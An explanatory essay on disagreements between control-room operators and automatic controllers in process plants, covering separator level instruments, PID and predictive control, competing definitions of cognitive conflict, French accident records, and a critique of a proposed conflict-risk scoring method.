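# Cognitive Conflict Between Human Operators and Automated Systems in Process Plants

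## How people and automatic systems share the running of a process plant

Process plants, such as refineries, chemical works, pipelines and power stations, turn raw material into products by moving fluids through vessels, pipes, pumps and furnaces. People and automatic systems run these plants together. Instruments measure the process, controllers move valves in response, and operators monitor the process from a control room and step in when they think they must. Because operators and automatic systems work on the same process with different information, they can conflict. A cognitive conflict is a difference between operator and automated system in observation, interpretation or intended action on the same process, whether or not the operator notices it.

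### A vessel that separates oil from gas

Wells often deliver oil and gas as a mixture. A separator is a closed steel vessel in which the mixture slows down enough for gravity to separate the gas from the oil. Gas rises and leaves at the top, while oil collects at the bottom and leaves through an outlet valve. If the oil level rises too high, liquid goes out with the gas and can damage the compressors downstream. If it drops too low, gas escapes down the oil line and can reach pumps and vessels that cannot withstand the pressure.

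Nobody can see through the steel, so operators depend on two devices. The sight glass is a translucent tube beside the vessel that joins it near the top and near the bottom, so that the liquid in the tube settles at roughly the height of the liquid inside. Somebody has to walk up to it and look. The level transmitter turns a physical measurement into a signal for the control room. A common type measures the difference in pressure between a low tap and a high tap on the vessel wall. Richard Arntzen, Shell's principal expert on separation, gives the arithmetic in an article for Oil and Gas Facilities. If liquid of density $\rho_L$ stands at height $h$, with gas of density $\rho_G$ above it and a distance $H$ between the taps, then

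$$\Delta p = \rho_L g h + \rho_G g (H - h)$$

and where the gas weighs very little, $h \approx \Delta p / (\rho_L g)$.

The transmitter measures pressure, and the level is inferred from that pressure and a density that an engineer has to supply. Any error in the density makes the level reading wrong. If the setting assumes oil at 800 kg/m³ and the vessel fills with a lighter oil at 650 kg/m³, the reading is about four-fifths of the true height, even though every component is working correctly.

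The sight glass needs no density setting, so that error does not affect it, but others do. Heavy oil can cool and stick in the tube, dirt or bacteria can foul it, and heat-driven flow can shift the liquid in it away from the true level. Foam in the vessel makes the level itself hard to define. Arntzen attributes more than 70% of reported separator failures to level instruments and controllers, but adds that sometimes the instrument works as intended and the fault lies in the choice of instrument or a poor understanding of the process around it.

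### The control loop

The US Department of Energy's *Process Controls*, a training handbook for people who run nuclear facilities, divides automatic control into measurement, comparison, computation and correction. On the separator, for example, an operator might set the target level, called the setpoint, at 50% of the measuring range when the transmitter signal corresponds to 56%. The controller subtracts the setpoint from the measured level and gets an error of 6 points. It uses the error to compute a new output, say 48% instead of 40%, and an actuator opens the outlet valve that much further. Oil leaves faster, the level and the signal fall, and the next comparison gives a smaller error.

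Most controllers of this kind compute their output by a formula with three terms, which gives proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control its name:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int e(t)\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $e$ is the measured level minus the setpoint, and a larger $u$ opens the valve further. The proportional term responds to the present error, but on its own it tends to leave a lasting error. The integral term adds up past error and keeps shifting the valve until the remaining error is gone. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, and separator level control rarely uses it.

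A weakness of the integral term is that a large, persistent error will drive the output to its limit, which the Department of Energy handbook calls "reset windup". A wide-open valve is a fair response if the oil really is too high, but the valve will also open fully if a transmitter has stuck at a high value, because the formula treats real and false errors the same way.

Model predictive control handles many variables at once. The controller uses a mathematical model of the process to predict how levels, pressures and flows would change over the coming minutes or hours under different adjustments. It picks the plan that best meets the targets within the limits, carries out the first step, measures again and makes a new plan. It often sends new setpoints to the PID controllers beneath it rather than moving valves directly, so an operator may see a setpoint change that no colleague made. *Shadow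 operator* (2023), a paper on training for air separation plants, reports that demand for such algorithms has grown significantly over three decades. It argues that operators must supervise them and intervene quickly when their decisions look abnormal, and says that existing training leaves the algorithms out entirely.

All of this describes automatic mode. In manual mode, the calculation no longer moves the valve. The instrument still provides data, but someone has to open or close the valve, according to *PRT 140*, a University of Alaska Fairbanks course for process technicians.

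Switching a controller between automatic and manual can make the valve jump if the two outputs differ, for example if the automatic output stands at 60% and the manual knob at 30%. To avoid the jump, operators match the two outputs first, or the equipment makes the idle output follow the active one. With the second arrangement, the valve stays still at first when an operator returns the controller to automatic, then begins to drift if the reading still differs from the setpoint. An operator who had closed the valve by hand because they distrusted the reading would see the controller slowly reopen it.

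### Who may decide what

Around the loop sit other devices and other people, each with its own information and its own powers.

| Part of the system | Source of its level information | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The level transmitter | How far to open the outlet valve, while in automatic |
| Alarm system | Usually the same transmitter | When to demand the operator's attention |
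| Board operator | Screens, alarms, radio reports | Setpoint, mode, valve position in manual, shutdown |
| Field operator | Sight glass, local gauges, own senses | Local checks and hand valves, normally by agreement with the board operator |
| Safety instrumented system | Its own separate sensor | Shutdown at a fixed limit, and nothing milder |

The board operator supervises and adjusts the process through screens in the control room. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of how operators respond to alarms, lists the operator's tasks as monitoring the process, managing alarms, diagnosing problems and carrying out control actions. *Representing human-automation challenges* (Andersson, 2014) likens the screens to a window on the plant. However, the level on the screen normally comes from the same transmitter that feeds the controller, so comparing the controller with the screen does not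 independently check the transmitter.

The field operator works among the equipment and can read the sight glass, listen to a pump or put a hand on a pipe. Only the field operator has evidence about the separator that does not pass through the control system.

Designers give a separator like this one up to five level marks: the normal level, a low and a high alarm, and beyond those a low and a high trip, where the plant shuts equipment down. An alarm notifies the operator that the process needs action, so Arntzen's Oil and Gas Facilities article advises designers to omit it where there is no time to act. The Norwegian standard NORSOK P002 calls for at least 30 seconds between one mark and the next, and the article cites a typical control-room response time of 15 to 25 seconds. At the minimum spacing, an operator therefore has very little time to work out what is wrong.

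The safety instrumented system is there in case the control system and the operator both fail. It has its own sensor and logic and shuts equipment down when a dangerous limit is reached. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wants it to be independent enough of the control system that one fault does not disable both. HSE also recommends that either the operator or the control system compare the protective sensor's reading with the control system's own to detect any disagreement.

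HSE also gives figures for how far each layer can be trusted. In a well-designed system, engineers typically assume that an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, or perhaps one time in a hundred with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. For an ordinary control system, they may claim no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of running. The operator figures are failures per demand and the control system figure is failures per hour, so they should not be used to rank people against machines. These failure rates are why a plant with a serious hazard does not rely on either one alone for its safety.

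HSE's *Operating procedures* calls for companies to set out clearly in writing when operators should intervene and when they should rely on the control system. Operators change setpoints and switch to manual control as part of their ordinary work, but overriding a trip needs authorisation and a record.

### Four roles for software

Software can take one of four roles in this arrangement, and the role settles what a disagreement with it looks like.

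An automatic system can display information, such as a plot of the separator level over the past hour. It can advise, for example by flagging that the level reading is rising although the inflow has dropped, and suggesting a check on the transmitter. It can act after approval, by preparing a new setpoint and waiting for the board operator to accept it. It can also act alone, as the PID controller and the safety instrumented system do. A single program may change roles, as when engineers run a model predictive controller as an adviser for some weeks before they let it control anything.

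*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic paper on what automation leaves for people to do, cites a list of four kinds of advice a computer can give an operator: what the underlying causes are, which problem matters most, what actions are available, and how to carry one out. Bainbridge saw little point in having a computer give instructions that a person merely passes on to the equipment, since a device driven by the computer could do this more reliably. An operator who follows advice also reacts more slowly than one who worked out the sequence of actions alone, and gets no practice at thinking.

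In *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, Wen (2023) argues that an automated system is a second decision-maker beside the operator because its sensor, controller and actuator let it perceive, process and act. On this view, even a simple level control loop can be a party to a disagreement, as newer, more advanced software can. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) describes such conventional control systems as the dominant form of automation in the process industries, with controllers that learn from data still on trial because the industry demands such high reliability. HSE's guidance likewise treats expert systems as support tools for operators and calls their use for direct control "novel".

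### Why a plant is not a cockpit or a car

Much of the research on people and automation comes from aviation and driving, and it does not all carry over.

A process plant has no single level of automation, unlike a car. Carmakers rate the whole vehicle on the SAE scale, which *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) summarises as running from level 0, no automation, to level 5, full automation. In a plant, at a given moment, a separator's level controller may be in automatic and its pressure controller in manual, while a model predictive controller adjusts setpoints on a neighbouring unit. The mix can also change with the phase of operation. Bainbridge notes that normal running and shutdown can be automatic while people handle start-up.

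Many process changes unfold over minutes or longer, so operators, unlike drivers, have time to think. The slowness also delays evidence that a decision was wrong. Some failures are still too fast for any human response, and Bainbridge gives the example of a pressurised-water reactor. Operators do not always use the time they have. *Shadow operator* breaks down the human errors in accidents as no action (40%), delayed action (31%), action that made things worse (24%) and inefficient action (5%).

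The state of a plant is also largely hidden, and good control can hide it further, an effect Bainbridge called camouflage. Suppose sand slowly blocks the separator's outlet valve. The controller compensates by opening the valve a little more each hour, so the level trend stays flat. Only the controller output shows the problem, as it rises from 40% to 60% to 90%. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can no longer compensate and the level starts to climb.

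Such signs are easy to miss in a large plant. Andersson describes a flow of thousands of measurements from the technical process, and control loops nested so that the output of one disturbs another. Operators need time to build up a picture of all this. According to Bainbridge, operators who controlled plants by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

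The "operator" of a process plant is often a team of people who work across shifts and trades and may disagree with one another. Cochran points out in *Managing Abnormal Situations in the Process Industries I* that no single member may understand the whole system, so each depends on what the others know and on what they remember to pass on. On the Piper Alpha oil platform, an operator began to start up equipment that a maintenance crew had not finished reconnecting, and the explosion and its aftermath killed 167 people.

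### Two readings of one level

Arntzen's article in Oil and Gas Facilities describes a real case in which a separator's level instruments contradicted each other. The separator had two pressure-difference transmitters and two nuclear gauges, which infer density from the radiation passing through the fluid. Because the mix of oil and water varied, the designers fed the density from the lowest section of the nuclear gauge into the transmitters' level formula. During an upset, the two kinds of instrument diverged. The operators responded to a high-level alarm, but gas was already flowing down the liquid line to a pump, which happens when the level is too low.

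Gas had reached the bottom section of the gauge, and the density figure fell to 400 kg/m³, the minimum the vendor had programmed. Because the formula divides by density, this made the calculated level too high. With a more realistic density of 875 kg/m³, the same pressure gives less than half the height, so the level may already have fallen past the low trip point. The operators' screen did not show the density figure. The instruments in each pair agreed with each other, and none had broken.

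Cochran mentions an opposite case, in which a chemical plant operator disbelieved a level reading that had triggered the safety interlocks. The operator overrode the interlocks, and the reactor exploded. Neither always believing the instrument nor always acting on one's doubts would have worked in both cases.

In the simple separator example, the transmitter reading climbs from 50% to 60%, and the controller opens the outlet valve. A field operator at the vessel radios in that the liquid in the sight glass is falling. If the transmitter is right, the controller is responding correctly, and closing the valve would send oil towards the compressors. If the sight glass is right, the controller is draining the vessel, and every minute in automatic brings gas closer to the oil line. The safety instrumented system will not act until its own sensor reaches a limit. The board operator, who cannot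 see the glass, must decide which reading to trust and whether to switch to manual while the valve is still opening.

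## What counts as a cognitive conflict, and what does not

Researchers in this area come from software agents, aviation and process safety, and they do not all mean the same thing by "conflict". If the transmitter reading rises while the liquid in the sight glass falls, most people would say that the field operator and the control system are in conflict. Some published definitions exclude this case because the operators and the controller have the same goal, a level of 50%.

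### Four definitions

In this literature, an agent is a person, program or machine that can decide and act. Castelfranchi's *Conflict Ontology* (2000) bases conflict on agents' goals. Wen's doctoral thesis on process plants, *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict* (2023), attributes three conditions for conflict to Castelfranchi: the agents have at least two contradictory goals, are aware of the contradiction, and must make a choice.

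Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, define conflict as the inability of one agent or a group to reach "a goal that matters". A goal can matter for safety, or because time or money is short. A contradiction that doesn't prevent anyone from reaching such a goal is therefore not a conflict. Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron, in *GHOST*, give the example of a pilot whose landing plan calls for flap setting 2 and good visibility, but who has flap setting 3 and bad visibility. Both facts contradict the plan, but only the visibility creates a conflict, because a plane can land with flap setting 3.

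Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *What the heck is it doing?*, define conflict by actions. Two actions are incoherent if one tends to take the system to one state and the other to a different state, and they conflict if this matters for safety or the mission. In the later wording that Wen's thesis takes from Pizziol, the actions are effective but nevertheless incoherent. The incoherence can be of three kinds:

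- **Physical:** the agents compete for something limited, such as engine thrust.
- **Epistemic:** both want the aircraft at 5,000 feet, but one estimates that it is at 6,000 and the other that it is at 4,000.
- **Logical:** one wants to climb to 6,000 feet and the other to descend to 2,000.

The separator dispute is epistemic, with one target and two estimates.

Wen's definition, developed with Faisal Khan and other process safety researchers, is the broadest. It covers any difference in how human and machine observe, interpret or act on one or more variables. In an observation conflict, they differ over a value, as when the level transmitter reads 60% and the sight glass 45%. In an interpretation conflict, both have the same 60% reading, but an alarm program classes it as a blocked outlet and the operator thinks it is a surge from the wells. In an action conflict, they differ over what to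 do, as when the controller opens the outlet valve but the operator wants it shut because the tank downstream is full. Observation conflict often leads to interpretation conflict and then to action conflict, but a conflict can also start at interpretation or go straight to action.

### Noticing, goals and simple controllers

Under the three conditions, the operator must notice a conflict for it to count. Castelfranchi (2015), in *The cognition of conflict*, seems to leave this open, asking whether there are objective conflicts of which the agents are unaware. A flight simulator experiment gives good reason to think there are. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, put ten pilots through three situations in which the autopilot's behaviour interfered with what the pilot was trying to do. Eight of them missed the first conflict,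 which led to a potential collision with another aircraft. If conflict required awareness, those eight would not have been in conflict with the autopilot, even though they were the pilots in most danger.

Whether the machine needs goals is harder to settle. A level controller's setpoint could be called a goal, but the controller cannot recognise that this goal contradicts somebody else's. Dehais and colleagues require only one party to have a goal, and they list weather among the things that can prevent that party from reaching it. Taken literally, their definition allows a pilot to be in conflict with fog. It is useful for studying pilots under pressure, but it does not distinguish machines from other obstacles.

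Pizziol and colleagues count an autopilot as an agent because it can change mode without the pilot's consent, and sometimes despite the pilot's actions. An ordinary PID controller moves its valve without the operator's consent but does not normally change its own mode, so it fits the reasoning behind this test better than the exact wording. It does meet Wen's test, which requires only perception, logic and execution.

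However, Wen's thesis adds a restriction that fits badly with the broad definition. An action conflict can occur only if the controller's priority is at least equal to the operator's, because otherwise the operator could just take over. A board operator can usually switch a level controller to manual, so under this rule the two could hardly ever have an action conflict. But an operator who has not noticed what the controller is doing will not know to overrule it.

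For process plants, the best choice is the broad definition without that restriction, including unnoticed differences. It admits trivial cases, such as two level readings half a point apart, so it needs a threshold to exclude them. Requiring that the difference matter would also exclude them, but in a slow process people often learn only afterwards which differences mattered.

### Is a level controller "AI"?

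Wen calls all of this "human-AI conflict" and argues that a sensor, a controller and an actuator already have "the basic units of AI". The single term has some merit because it lets one theory cover everything from a float valve to a neural network. Wen concedes that "human-machine conflict" would be more accurate, but thinks that term hides the machine's part in perceiving and deciding.

This criterion is too broad, because a household thermostat connected to a boiler would also meet it. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, separate automatic from autonomous systems and class even a cruise missile as automatic, because people made all the choices before launch. A PID controller is automatic too, because engineers fix its formula and settings in advance. Wen also writes that AI has no value judgment and should not take priority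 over people, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a "second decision-maker".

The case against calling a PID controller AI seems stronger than the case for it. An engineer can calculate what a PID controller will do from its readings and settings, but can't do this as easily for a program that has learned from data. Operators need to know which of the two they are dealing with. A cognitive conflict can still involve a controller that is not AI.

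### What conflict is not

A conflict exists between two parties, so it is different from an equipment fault. Wen's thesis treats conflict as the result of a fault, which is often right but not always. In the Oil and Gas Facilities case, the level instruments contradicted each other although none had broken. A fault can also exist without a conflict if nobody has evidence against the bad reading.

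To call an action a human error, someone has to know what the person should have done. Dehais and colleagues point out that a procedure does not always exist, that operators sometimes replace procedures with safer ones, and that experts make errors all the time and fix most of them. A cognitive conflict does not depend on knowing the correct action. It exists before anyone knows whether the operator or the automated system is right, and the operator may well be right.

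Operators often experience automation surprise well after the conflict began. Pizziol and colleagues describe a test flight in July 2011 of an unmanned aircraft whose plan led first to waypoint alpha and then to waypoint beta. When it began to rain, the safety pilot took manual control and unintentionally flew over alpha. The software moved on to the next leg, but the procedure on the ground display did not. After the rain, the pilot handed control back and the aircraft headed for beta. The team expected it to fly to alpha and began to panic. The conflict started when the aircraft passed over alpha, but the surprise came only when it turned toward beta. The team knew that the autopilot was flying but were wrong about which part of the plan it was carrying out, so this was not mode confusion in the strict sense.

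Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that do not fit together, or of acting against one's beliefs. It occurs within one person. An operator who has just told the field crew that the level is fine, and then sees a gas alarm at the pump, may feel it strongly. The terms are easy to confuse because Dehais and colleagues also use "cognitive conflict" for a clash they want to provoke in a pilot's own reasoning ("if I land, I crash").

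Colleagues can also disagree about a level, and their disagreement may turn into hostility. *The ontology of conflict*, a study of how people use the word "conflict", finds two basic meanings: hostility between people and incompatibility between propositions. Incompatibility tends to produce hostility when people feel personally questioned. A level controller cannot take offence, so its conflict with the operator is only an incompatibility, though the operator may feel irritated.

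### When the software can argue back

Conversational software may change this. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) propose in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* that conflict with AI comes in two types, depending on how the person thinks of the system.

Someone who thinks of the AI as an advanced tool will treat a disagreement as technical. Suppose a diagnostic program gives the transmitter reading more weight than the pump noise, and the operator does the opposite. More data or a look at the weights can settle the disagreement. Someone who thinks of the AI as a humanlike teammate may instead see the disagreement in terms of motives, and think the assistant is unsupportive or is taking over the operator's job. Matthews and colleagues expect the kinds of conflict found in human teams to appear in this case: relationship conflict (dislike), process conflict (who should do what) and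 status conflict (who ranks above whom). Better data will not settle these conflicts, which call for dialogue and for trust in the system's intentions as well as its accuracy.

The theory is preliminary, as the paper acknowledges. It offers some evidence that people dislike robots or resist their authority, but its own experiments concern judging security threats, which is very different from running a refinery. Which of the two types occurs also depends more on the user than on the software. Two operators could receive the same message from the same assistant, and one would check the transmitter while the other felt insulted.

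An operator's resentment of an assistant is not in itself a cognitive conflict in the sense used here, because it is not a difference about the process. But it can easily cause one if the operator stops reading the assistant's messages.

### Three cases

The definitions come apart when applied to particular cases. All three of these invented ones concern the separator.

A dirty line to the level transmitter makes its reading drift to 56% while the sight glass stays at 50%. The field operator reports the difference, the board operator switches to manual, and a technician flushes the line. The reading returns to 50%, and the level never leaves its normal range.

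*The changed setpoint.* The board operator lowers the setpoint to 40% to make room for a large volume of liquid coming down the pipeline. Ten minutes later a model predictive controller raises it to 60%. The operator is busy with a furnace and does not notice.

Suppose the level transmitter sticks at exactly 50%, the setpoint. The controller computes no error and leaves the valve where it is. The inflow has dropped, so the real level is falling, but the screen shows a flat line at 50%. The operator is satisfied, and nobody goes out to check the sight glass.

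| Case | Castelfranchi's three conditions | Dehais and colleagues | Pizziol and colleagues | Wen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty line | No | No | No, since nothing that mattered was affected | Yes, observation |
| Changed setpoint | No, since neither party is aware | Yes | Yes | Yes, action |
| Stuck transmitter | No | Arguable | No | No |

The stuck transmitter is a case of false agreement, in which the operator and the automated system share the same wrong view of the plant. Because their views do not differ, there is no conflict to reveal the error, and any definition based on difference excludes the case. The definition based on goals might cover it, since the operator cannot keep gas out of the oil line while believing the transmitter's reading, but only someone who already knew the true level could apply that definition.

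False agreement matters most for safety because nothing prompts anyone to check. The dirty line wastes some time, but it brings a technician to the vessel. Even the changed setpoint leaves two numbers, 40 and 60, that an alarm could compare. With the stuck transmitter, everything appears normal, and the operator has no reason to doubt the reading until gas reaches the pump or the safety instrumented system's separate sensor reaches its limit. An AI adviser that used the same transmitter would only make the operator more confident in the false reading.

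Two real accidents in the French Ministry of Ecology, Sustainable Development and Energy's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation*, which draws on the French industrial accident database ARIA, come close to this. In January 2009, a valve separating a gasoline pipeline from a heating oil pipeline failed to close properly, but the control room received information that it had closed. About 2,600 cubic metres of heating oil contaminated with gasoline reached 2,070 customers, and a small explosion at a fuel retailer slightly burned two people.

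In the other accident, at a chemical plant in March 2005, a badly calibrated pressure sensor caused a control valve to close, and 0.6 tonnes of hydrogen chloride escaped from the furnaces over ten minutes. The control room did not detect the drift. An employee who lived next door saw the cloud and alerted the guards. The plant already had a second pressure measurement but no means of comparing the two. It later installed an alarm for any deviation between them, so that the same drift would show up as an observation conflict.

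### What the French accident records show

The same synthesis gives a rough breakdown of what went wrong in control rooms in 325 French accidents recorded up to the end of 2012. In 50 of them, the problem was missing automation. The other 275 involved a failure in what the ministry calls the processing function, meaning the computers, programs and displays and the people supervising them. Component failures directly caused 102 of these accidents, and monitoring errors directly caused 173 (63%).

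About half of the monitoring errors were errors of perception, in which the operator did not receive or fully notice the information. More than a quarter were errors of interpretation, in which the operator had the information but misunderstood the state of the process. Wrong decisions made up a small share, and most of them involved distrust of the automation. Slips in carrying out a decision were the rarest. In 70% of the monitoring errors, the operator reacted too late or not at all.

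In nearly 80% of the "perception error" cases, the operator lacked the necessary measurements because something had broken or because nobody had planned to monitor them. The term wrongly suggests that these operators were inattentive. "Monitoring error" is also an unfair name for these cases, which make up roughly 70 of the 173 accidents.

These categories do not match the three forms of conflict. The hydrogen chloride leak and a 1999 accident at a sodium tank both count as perception errors. In the 1999 accident, a high-level alarm sounded while the operator assigned to watch the tank was busy in another unit, and the sodium overflowed and exploded on the snow outside. The automatic system had correctly detected the high level but the operator did not know of it, which is an unnoticed observation conflict. In the hydrogen chloride leak, neither the operator nor the automatic system was correct.

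A 2005 case at a deep-freezing plant is closer to pure action conflict. An employee who wanted to speed up de-icing switched to manual control and turned off the condenser fans. Pressure rose until a safety valve released 30 kg of ammonia. Nothing in the account suggests that the employee and the system differed over any reading.

The Ministry of Ecology, Sustainable Development and Energy acknowledges that its sample has limits. Its analysts searched the ARIA database by keyword and kept only accidents described in enough detail to understand. ARIA records events, not equipment reliability, and reporting varies between industries, partly because inspectors watch some sites more closely. Chemical plants account for 54% of the cases, in part because France has so many of them.

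The ministry covered sensor failures in a separate report, so this sample probably also underrepresents the faults most likely to produce false agreement. The finding that wrong information accounted for fewer than a tenth of interpretation errors is therefore weak evidence that false agreement is rare. The database also covers only accidents, which leaves out conflicts that operators resolved in time, so it cannot show how often a conflict leads to harm.

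## Measuring the gap between operator and controller

Detecting a conflict while it is happening requires measuring it. Wen, Khan and colleagues developed a method for process plants that assigns a number to each of the three forms of conflict, tracks that number over time and converts it into a risk score. The first two steps are simple and could be useful, but the risk score is much harder to defend.

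### Three differences

The observation difference is the controller's reading minus the operator's:

$$d_x(t) = x_C(t) - x_H(t)$$

If the level transmitter gives 0.56 m and the operator reads 0.50 m at the sight glass, $d_x$ is 0.06 m.

Two readings of the same level rarely match exactly, so the method needs a limit. Wen assumes that the level normally varies around its mean with a standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the operator's reading equals the controller's on average. An observation conflict exists when $d_x$ falls outside the range from $-\sigma$ to $+\sigma$. This limit is much tighter than the one for a fault, which requires a reading more than $3\sigma$ from the mean.

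The action difference compares what each party does with the valve:

$$d_u(t) = u_C(t) - u_H(t)$$

The limit for an action conflict depends on how strongly a party normally reacts to the level. It is $|g'(x_0)|\,\sigma$, where $g$ is the function that turns a reading into a valve opening and $g'(x_0)$ is its slope at the setpoint. If $\sigma$ is 1 cm and the normal reaction is to move the valve 2 percentage points for each centimetre, the two parties have an action conflict once their valve openings differ by more than 2 points. An operator who is only watching has no valve opening to compare, so the method uses the opening that corresponds to the setpoint.

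Wen adds two conditions. The controller's priority must at least equal the operator's, and both readings must already be more than $3\sigma$ from normal, which confirms the fault.

Interpretations have no natural unit, so Wen lists the possible interpretations, assigns each one a probability for the operator and another for the controller, and measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities by cross-entropy. Suppose an operator is certain that a rising level means a surge from the wells. If a diagnostic program gives that explanation a probability of 90%, the cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.1. If the program gives it only 20%, the cross-entropy is about 1.6.

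### Growing or shrinking

A conflict grows when the difference and its derivative have the same sign, and shrinks when their signs are opposite. Above the upper limit, a positive derivative therefore means that the gap is growing, while below the lower limit a negative one does, because the difference is falling further from zero.

| Difference | Derivative positive | Derivative negative |
|---|---|---|
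| Above the upper limit | Growing | Shrinking |
| Within the limits | No conflict | No conflict |
| Below the lower limit | Shrinking | Growing |

Wen calls these two trends divergence and convergence. Resolution begins at the turning point, where the derivative passes through zero and the gap starts to close. Real signals are noisy, so the method first smooths them with a moving average. Smoothing adds a delay, and an average over the past 60 seconds runs about 30 seconds behind a steady ramp.

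A shrinking gap only means the operator and controller are closer to agreement. They may be converging on the wrong level, for example if the operator stops trusting a correct sight glass and accepts the transmitter's false reading.

### Three episodes in a simulated separator

Wen tried the method on a computer model of an oil and gas separator 1 m high, with a setpoint of 0.5 m and a standard deviation of 0.01 m. A PID controller acts on the transmitter reading, and the "operator" acts on a level gauge. Both move the same valve, which controls the inflow, so opening it raises the level. The simulation runs for 3,000 seconds and contains three faults.

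In the first episode, the real level stays normal throughout, but the transmitter reading starts to climb at 500 seconds and sets off an alarm at 600. The operator sees a normal level in the gauge and suspects that sand has fouled the transmitter. The operator flushes it at 800 seconds, and the reading is back to normal by 900. This is an observation conflict without an action conflict, since the operator never touches the valve. According to the thesis, the controller does not respond to the false reading either, which is odd because a PID controller in automatic normally would.

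The second episode begins at 1,200 seconds, when the transmitter and gauge readings are both falling but differ significantly. From 1,300 seconds the controller opens the valve while the operator tries to stop it from opening too far. At 1,600 seconds the operator finds that the transmitter is giving wrong readings and resets it, and the level is normal again at 1,700.

In the third episode, nobody finds the cause. The transmitter reading starts rising at 2,000 seconds and the alarm sounds at 2,060, but the operator sees the level falling. The controller closes the valve while the operator opens it. These opposing actions break the valve at 2,500 seconds and it goes fully open. The vessel overflows 20 seconds later.

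At that point both differences drop to zero. Wen acknowledges that calling this convergence would be meaningless, but by the method's measure the conflict is over, even though oil is spilling out of the vessel.

The published numbers also fail to meet one of Wen's conditions for an action conflict, that both readings be outside the range from 0.47 to 0.53 m. At 2,060 seconds, when the action conflict began according to the thesis, the transmitter reads 0.54 m and the difference is 0.04 m, so the operator must be reading about 0.50 m, which is the setpoint.

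### From a gap to a risk score

The method gives each gap a "probability". For a gap at or above the upper limit,

$$P = \frac{F(d_x) - F(\sigma)}{F(d_{max}) - F(\sigma)}$$

Here $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $d_{max}$ is the largest possible gap, 1 m in this vessel. $F(\sigma)$ is 0.841 and $F(d_{max})$ is practically 1. Gaps below the lower limit get the mirror image of this formula, and gaps within the limits get zero.

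The thesis defines severity as the inverse of a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10. With those parameters it reduces to

$$S = 1 - (1 - P)^{1/10}$$

and the risk is $R = P \times S$. These are the values that Wen gives for the third episode:

| Time | Gap | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,030 s | 0.02 m | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 2,060 s | 0.04 m | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
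| 2,080 s | 0.05 m | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2,500 s | 0.30 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the gap of 0.02 m is two standard deviations, so $F$ is 0.977. The probability is (0.977 − 0.841) / (1 − 0.841), or 0.86. The severity is 1 − 0.14^0.1, or 0.18, and the risk is 0.15.

This is well above the published 0.09, because the thesis rounds its gaps to the nearest centimetre. A gap of 0.017 m gives a probability of 0.72, a severity of 0.12 and a risk of 0.09, which is close to the published row. So a difference of 3 mm nearly doubles the risk score, and probably no one can read a sight glass to 3 mm.

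### What the score leaves out

Ordinary risk assessment estimates probability and severity separately. The probability that a vessel will overflow depends on its valves and instruments, while the severity depends on what it contains and who is nearby. Wen calculates severity from probability, and probability from the gap. The "risk" is therefore just the gap on a different scale, and the same gap would give the same risk for a tank of water as for a tank of gasoline.

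The probability measures how unusual the gap is. It is the share of all gaps that would pass the upper limit in normal running and be smaller than this one, out of all those that would pass the limit. It is not really the probability of a conflict either, because a conflict exists by definition once the gap has passed the limit.

Wen reports that in the first episode the gap grew by 0.00051 m per second between 500 and 800 seconds, which brings it to about 0.15 m. The formulas then give a risk score of 1.00, the same as when the valve failed in the third episode, although one situation needed a flush and the other ended in a spill. The score is already 0.99 at a gap of 0.10 m, so it barely changes for larger gaps.

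False agreement is worse still: with a stuck transmitter, the gap is zero and so is the risk, however low the real level falls.

In the third episode, the risk score rises from 0.09 to 0.77 in 50 seconds, and Wen concludes that this leaves an operator without adequate time to respond. But the valve fails only at 2,500 seconds, more than seven minutes after the alarm, so the short deadline comes from the formula, and the operator had plenty of time in the simulated plant.

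Wen has used several formulas for severity, and they give different results. Wen's 2023 overview, *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, defines severity as $e^d - 1$, where $d$ is the gap, and gives no new data to support the change. With this formula, severity depends on the unit of measurement. A gap of 0.30 m has a severity of 0.35, but the same gap written as 30 cm has a severity of about ten trillion. The gap must therefore be expressed without units, but the overview gives no method for doing this.

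The measure of interpretation also has problems. Two people who both think that a surge and a blockage are equally likely agree, but the cross-entropy of their views is 0.69, not zero. If two parties are certain of different explanations, the cross-entropy should be infinite, but the thesis gives 36.04 divided by the number of possible interpretations. The figure 36.04 equals $-\ln(2.2 \times 10^{-16})$, where $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$ is the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, so the top of the scale probably comes from the software.

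In a second separator simulation, Wen calculates an interpretation gap of 0.000023 on a scale that runs to 0.36. The gap is less than a fifteen-thousandth of the maximum, yet the probability comes out at 0.62 and the risk at 1.52, three times the thesis's threshold for action. This happens because the formula takes the twentieth root of the ratio of the gap to the maximum, which makes almost any gap look large. Wen assumes the parameters behind that root and does not estimate them from data.

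### Where to set the limit

If the differences follow the normal distribution that Wen assumes, about 32% of them will fall outside one standard deviation when nothing is wrong. One check a minute would then produce about 19 conflicts an hour on a healthy separator. A limit of three standard deviations would reduce this to about one every six hours.

Wen concedes that the limit is "relatively strict" but sees an advantage in this, because conflicts then show up earlier than faults. The third episode gives this some support, since the gap had passed its limit by the 2,030-second mark, 30 seconds before the alarm. But for an operator who has to react to each warning, 19 false ones an hour seems a lot to accept for 30 seconds' notice.

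The choice of $\sigma$ is also questionable. It describes how much the level moves, but both readings are of the same level, so subtracting one from the other should largely cancel this movement and leave mainly the errors of the transmitter and the person reading the gauge. A plant could find a sensible limit by recording both readings during normal running and measuring how far apart they usually are.

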